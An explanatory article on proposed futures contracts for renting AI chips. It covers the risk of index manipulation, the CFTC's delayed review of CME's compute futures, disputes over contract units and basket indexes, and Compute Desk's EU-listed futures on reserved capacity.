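A thin market is a problem because an index based on it can be profitable to manipulate. Suppose customers rent 20,000 H100-hours a day at $2.77 an hour on the marketplaces that feed an index, and the index is an average weighted by hours. A trader who rents another 2,222 hours a day at $3.77 raises the average by 10 cents. Doing this for 30 days costs about $251,000, even if the trader leaves the chips idle. If the same trader holds 10,000 futures contracts that settle on the month's average, the 10-cent rise is worth $730,000.

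Limiting how many contracts one trader may hold would help. With a limit of 3,000, the trader would gain $219,000 from the futures but lose money overall. The CFTC asked how to estimate the supply of compute in order to set such limits.

### Supporters, critics and their interests

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without an American market, trading could move to scattered platforms or to exchanges abroad. Supporters also say futures prices would help lenders who accept GPUs as collateral estimate what the chips will earn, and so what they would be worth if a borrower defaulted.

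Ornn, whose index Kalshi uses, recommended applying the existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation (Lai, 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*).

Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of the index company Compute Desk, warned that traders would probably manipulate indexes of on-demand and short-term rental prices. He argued that those markets are small, so their prices are cheap to move. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, considers compute futures useful in principle but worries about how companies construct the indexes. He pointed out that related companies can trade with each other to create an impression of demand. In the example above, a trader who rented the chips from an affiliate would get most of the $251,000 back.

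Kelly Littlepage, the founder of OneChronos, goes further. Chmiel quotes him as saying that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity".

Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Bahou's company publishes a rival index based on longer rentals, and Littlepage wants approval for a marketplace that accounts for differences between orders. Piskorski has no obvious stake, and his objection is narrower because a better index could resolve it.

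### CME's complaint about Kalshi

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that the CFTC was treating his company more strictly than Kalshi. At a CFTC committee meeting on 20 August, he said it "doesn't make any sense" that Kalshi could get instant approval for a compute contract while CME had to go through a 60-day comment period. *CFTC Chair Selig Seems Ignorant About Contracts Agency Regulates* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied by asking whether CME had ever had problems with manipulation. Duffy didn't answer directly. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) covered the same complaint.

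Duffy has a point, because the ban on easily manipulated contracts applies to every exchange that the CFTC regulates, and Kalshi's contracts settle on an index of private deals. But part of the difference may come from the procedure each exchange used. Duffy said that exchanges had certified 2,500 contracts themselves since January 2025 and that the CFTC had opposed none of them. The CFTC has been extending a formal review of CME's futures, which suggests that CME asked for approval instead.

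The amount of money at stake is another reason to examine CME more closely. The maximum payout on Kalshi's outstanding contracts in late July equals the value of about 256 of CME's H100 contracts at $2.77, so a trader would gain little on Kalshi by manipulating Ornn's index. The incentive to manipulate an index grows once large futures positions depend on it, and a trader with contracts on both exchanges could profit twice if both exchanges used the same index.

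### Two delays

CNA's *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* quotes the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, as saying that America "cannot win the AI race" without a robust derivatives market for compute. He was then the only member of the commission, which normally has five, so no colleague could outvote him.

Even so, the CFTC told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026). *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later".

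The second delay came within weeks. At the CFTC's request, CME agreed on 4 November to extend the review by another 60 days, according to a letter obtained by The Information. Counting from 9 November, the review would run to 8 January 2027. The Financial Times reported that the extension would be at least 60 days and that trading could begin in early 2027 at the soonest, according to a Taiwanese summary of the FT story, 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. The CFTC had not announced the decision and declined to comment. It planned further meetings with the companies that compile the indexes.

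CME consented on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract during the extra 60 days, whether by certifying it or by obtaining approval. It is unclear whether the CFTC accepted this condition, or whether "similar" would include new contracts on Kalshi. If the CFTC did accept it, CME still had a chance to be first despite the delay.

### One chip or a universal unit

Exchanges also disagree about what a compute contract should measure. CME and Kalshi prefer a separate contract for each chip. According to Bulusu (2026), in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*, Kalshi believes that separate H100, H200 and B200 contracts can cover the different risks of training, inference and the most advanced work.

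Rental prices in 2026 support this view. Between early March and the time of Al Bayan's article, the B200's rent rose by about $3.55 an hour and the H100's by about $1.07, though the earlier prices come from Ornn's index. If a company had hedged each B200 with 2.28 H100 contracts, the ratio of the two chips' dense 16-bit speeds, it would have gained $2.43 an hour per B200, covering only 69% of the increase in its rent.

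The drawback of separate contracts is that they divide the trading. CME has no contract for companies that rent H200s, and it would have to add one for every important new chip. One grade can still serve as a benchmark for others. Al Bayan points out that West Texas Intermediate is a tiny share of the world's crude oil but guides prices elsewhere. But a grade of oil does not become obsolete, as the H100 will.

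A universal unit would avoid this by pricing computation itself. The cost of an operation at peak speed is:

rent per operation = hourly rent ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600)

At its dense 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, an H100 provides up to 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and a B200 provides up to 8.10 × 10^18. Dividing each chip's hourly rent by its figure gives 78 cents per 10^18 FLOP for the H100 and 72 cents for the B200. The table repeats the calculation for other possible units, using the specifications from the earlier comparison of chips.

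| Unit | H100 at $2.77 an hour | B200 at $5.86 an hour | B200 compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP, dense BF16 | $0.78 | $0.72 | 7% cheaper |
| 10^18 FLOP, fastest floating-point format | $0.39 (FP8) | $0.18 (FP4) | 53% cheaper |
| 1,000 terabytes read from memory | $0.23 | $0.20 | 11% cheaper |
| One kilowatt-hour of chip power | $3.96 | $5.86 | 48% dearer |

The B200 is therefore either much cheaper or much more expensive than the H100, depending on the unit. The last row is relevant to a plan by Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. In May, ICE announced futures on Ornn's GPU indexes, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE's Owner Plans Its Own Futures Market for Computing Power* (2026). Chmiel describes a different ICE design, based on an index that adjusts computing capacity for its energy use. If that index divided rents by chip power,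 it would rise whenever customers moved to chips that did more work per watt and rented for correspondingly more, even though the price per operation had fallen.

Customers also get less than peak speed. If a company achieves 40% utilisation on H100s but only 35% on newer B200s, 10^18 useful operations cost $1.94 on the H100 and $2.07 on the B200. That gap of five percentage points reverses the ranking in the table's first row.

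The CFTC mentioned another possible unit, a stated number of tokens from a language model. This would be closer to what many businesses buy, but the computation needed to produce a token depends on the model, so the contract would have to specify which model.

### A basket and its ageing chips

A basket combines the rents of several chips in one index. The blockchain platform Injective offers perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, on such an index, according to BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site. The index gives the H100 a weight of 40%, the B200 25%, the H200 15%, and the A100 and the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, 10% each. A London company, LO:TECH, calculates the underlying prices as a moving average that it updates hourly.

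Three-quarters of the weight is on chips older than the B200. Suppose that over the next year customers move to newer hardware, the rents of those four older chips fall by 30%, and the B200's rent rises by 20%. If the weights apply to percentage changes in rent, the result is:

| Chip | Weight | Change in rent | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | −30% | −12.0% |
| B200 | 25% | +20% | +5.0% |
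| H200 | 15% | −30% | −4.5% |
| A100 | 10% | −30% | −3.0% |
| RTX 4090 | 10% | −30% | −3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | −17.5% |

The index falls by 17.5% in a year when its best chip becomes more expensive. A trader who took the index as a measure of demand for AI would wrongly conclude that demand had fallen. If the H100 and the B200 swapped weights, the same changes in rent would lower the index by only 10%.

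Injective lets traders take positions worth up to ten times their stake, and at that level a 10% fall wipes out the stake. A 25% fall in the H100's rent would be enough to cause that fall, even if every other rent stayed the same.

Whoever runs an index must eventually replace old chips with new ones, and the rules for doing so can change the payout. If the index were a weighted average of rents in dollars and the A100 had a 10% weight, replacing the A100 at $1.50 with a new chip at $8 would raise the index by 65 cents overnight. Stock indexes avoid such jumps by rescaling the total so that the replacement itself doesn't change it. A long-term market on a basket of chips needs this rule in writing, and the dates on which the weights may change.

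A contract for a single chip also ages, but more obviously. By September 2029, the last month in CME's planned first listing, the H100 will be about seven years old. Few customers may still be renting it on demand, and an index based on few deals is easier to manipulate. The contract would still measure the H100's rental price, though, and traders would know which chip they were betting on.

### Compute Desk's futures on reserved capacity

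While CME waited, trading in a different kind of compute future began in Europe. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced the first such futures on a trading venue regulated in the European Union. The Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the venue's operator, PM MTF Ltd, and only professional traders admitted as members can trade there. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that trading might move abroad, and in this case an American index company took its benchmarks to a venue supervised in Cyprus.

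The contracts settle in cash against four daily indexes, for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Compute Desk builds the indexes from private deals for bulk, reserved capacity, and says it verifies those deals. Customers rent most compute this way, so the indexes should match a large AI company's costs better than on-demand rates do. They should also cost more to manipulate. A trader might distort an on-demand index with a few thousand dollars a day, but a single reservation of 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.20 per GPU-hour costs about $19 million.

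Reserved deals also have weaknesses. Companies sign them less often, so a daily index may have to rely on old deals or on estimates. They also differ in length, and Compute Desk didn't explain in its announcement how it compares a three-month reservation with a three-year one. If the index recorded a three-year deal at $2.00 on Monday and a three-month deal at $2.60 on Tuesday, without adjusting for length, it would show a 30% rise even if the price for each length had stayed the same.

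The CFTC's question about unverifiable data applies to these indexes at least as much as to Silicon Data's. Compute Desk says the indexes comply with international principles and EU rules for benchmarks, which is some reassurance about how it runs them, but outsiders still can't see the deals. On-demand prices are easier to check, but distorting them costs less.

### The failure of bandwidth trading

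Around 2000, energy companies led by Enron tried to turn another technical service into a commodity by offering contracts on bandwidth, the capacity to send data over fibre-optic networks. Al Bayan reports that the companies struggled to agree on a standard because reliability, quality and service varied widely. Attempts to organise the market ended when Enron collapsed.

Like GPU time, bandwidth can't be stored, its value depends on location and quality, and a few companies control much of the supply. But a GPU is easier to define than a network connection, because two H100s of the same type have the same peak speed wherever they are. An index company therefore has to adjust only for the network, the location and the terms of the rental.

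The failure had more than one cause. Enron was the buyer or seller in every trade on its own platform, so its bankruptcy would have damaged the market even if there had been an agreed standard. CME's clearing house would instead stand between buyers and sellers, which protects traders if one of them fails but doesn't improve a poor index.

Electricity is a more encouraging precedent, and the CFTC cited it in its request. Power is also hard to store, yet companies have traded futures on it for decades. They can do so partly because grid operators in much of the United States run auctions and publish the resulting prices. GPU time is also sold on online marketplaces, but private deals still account for most of the spending.
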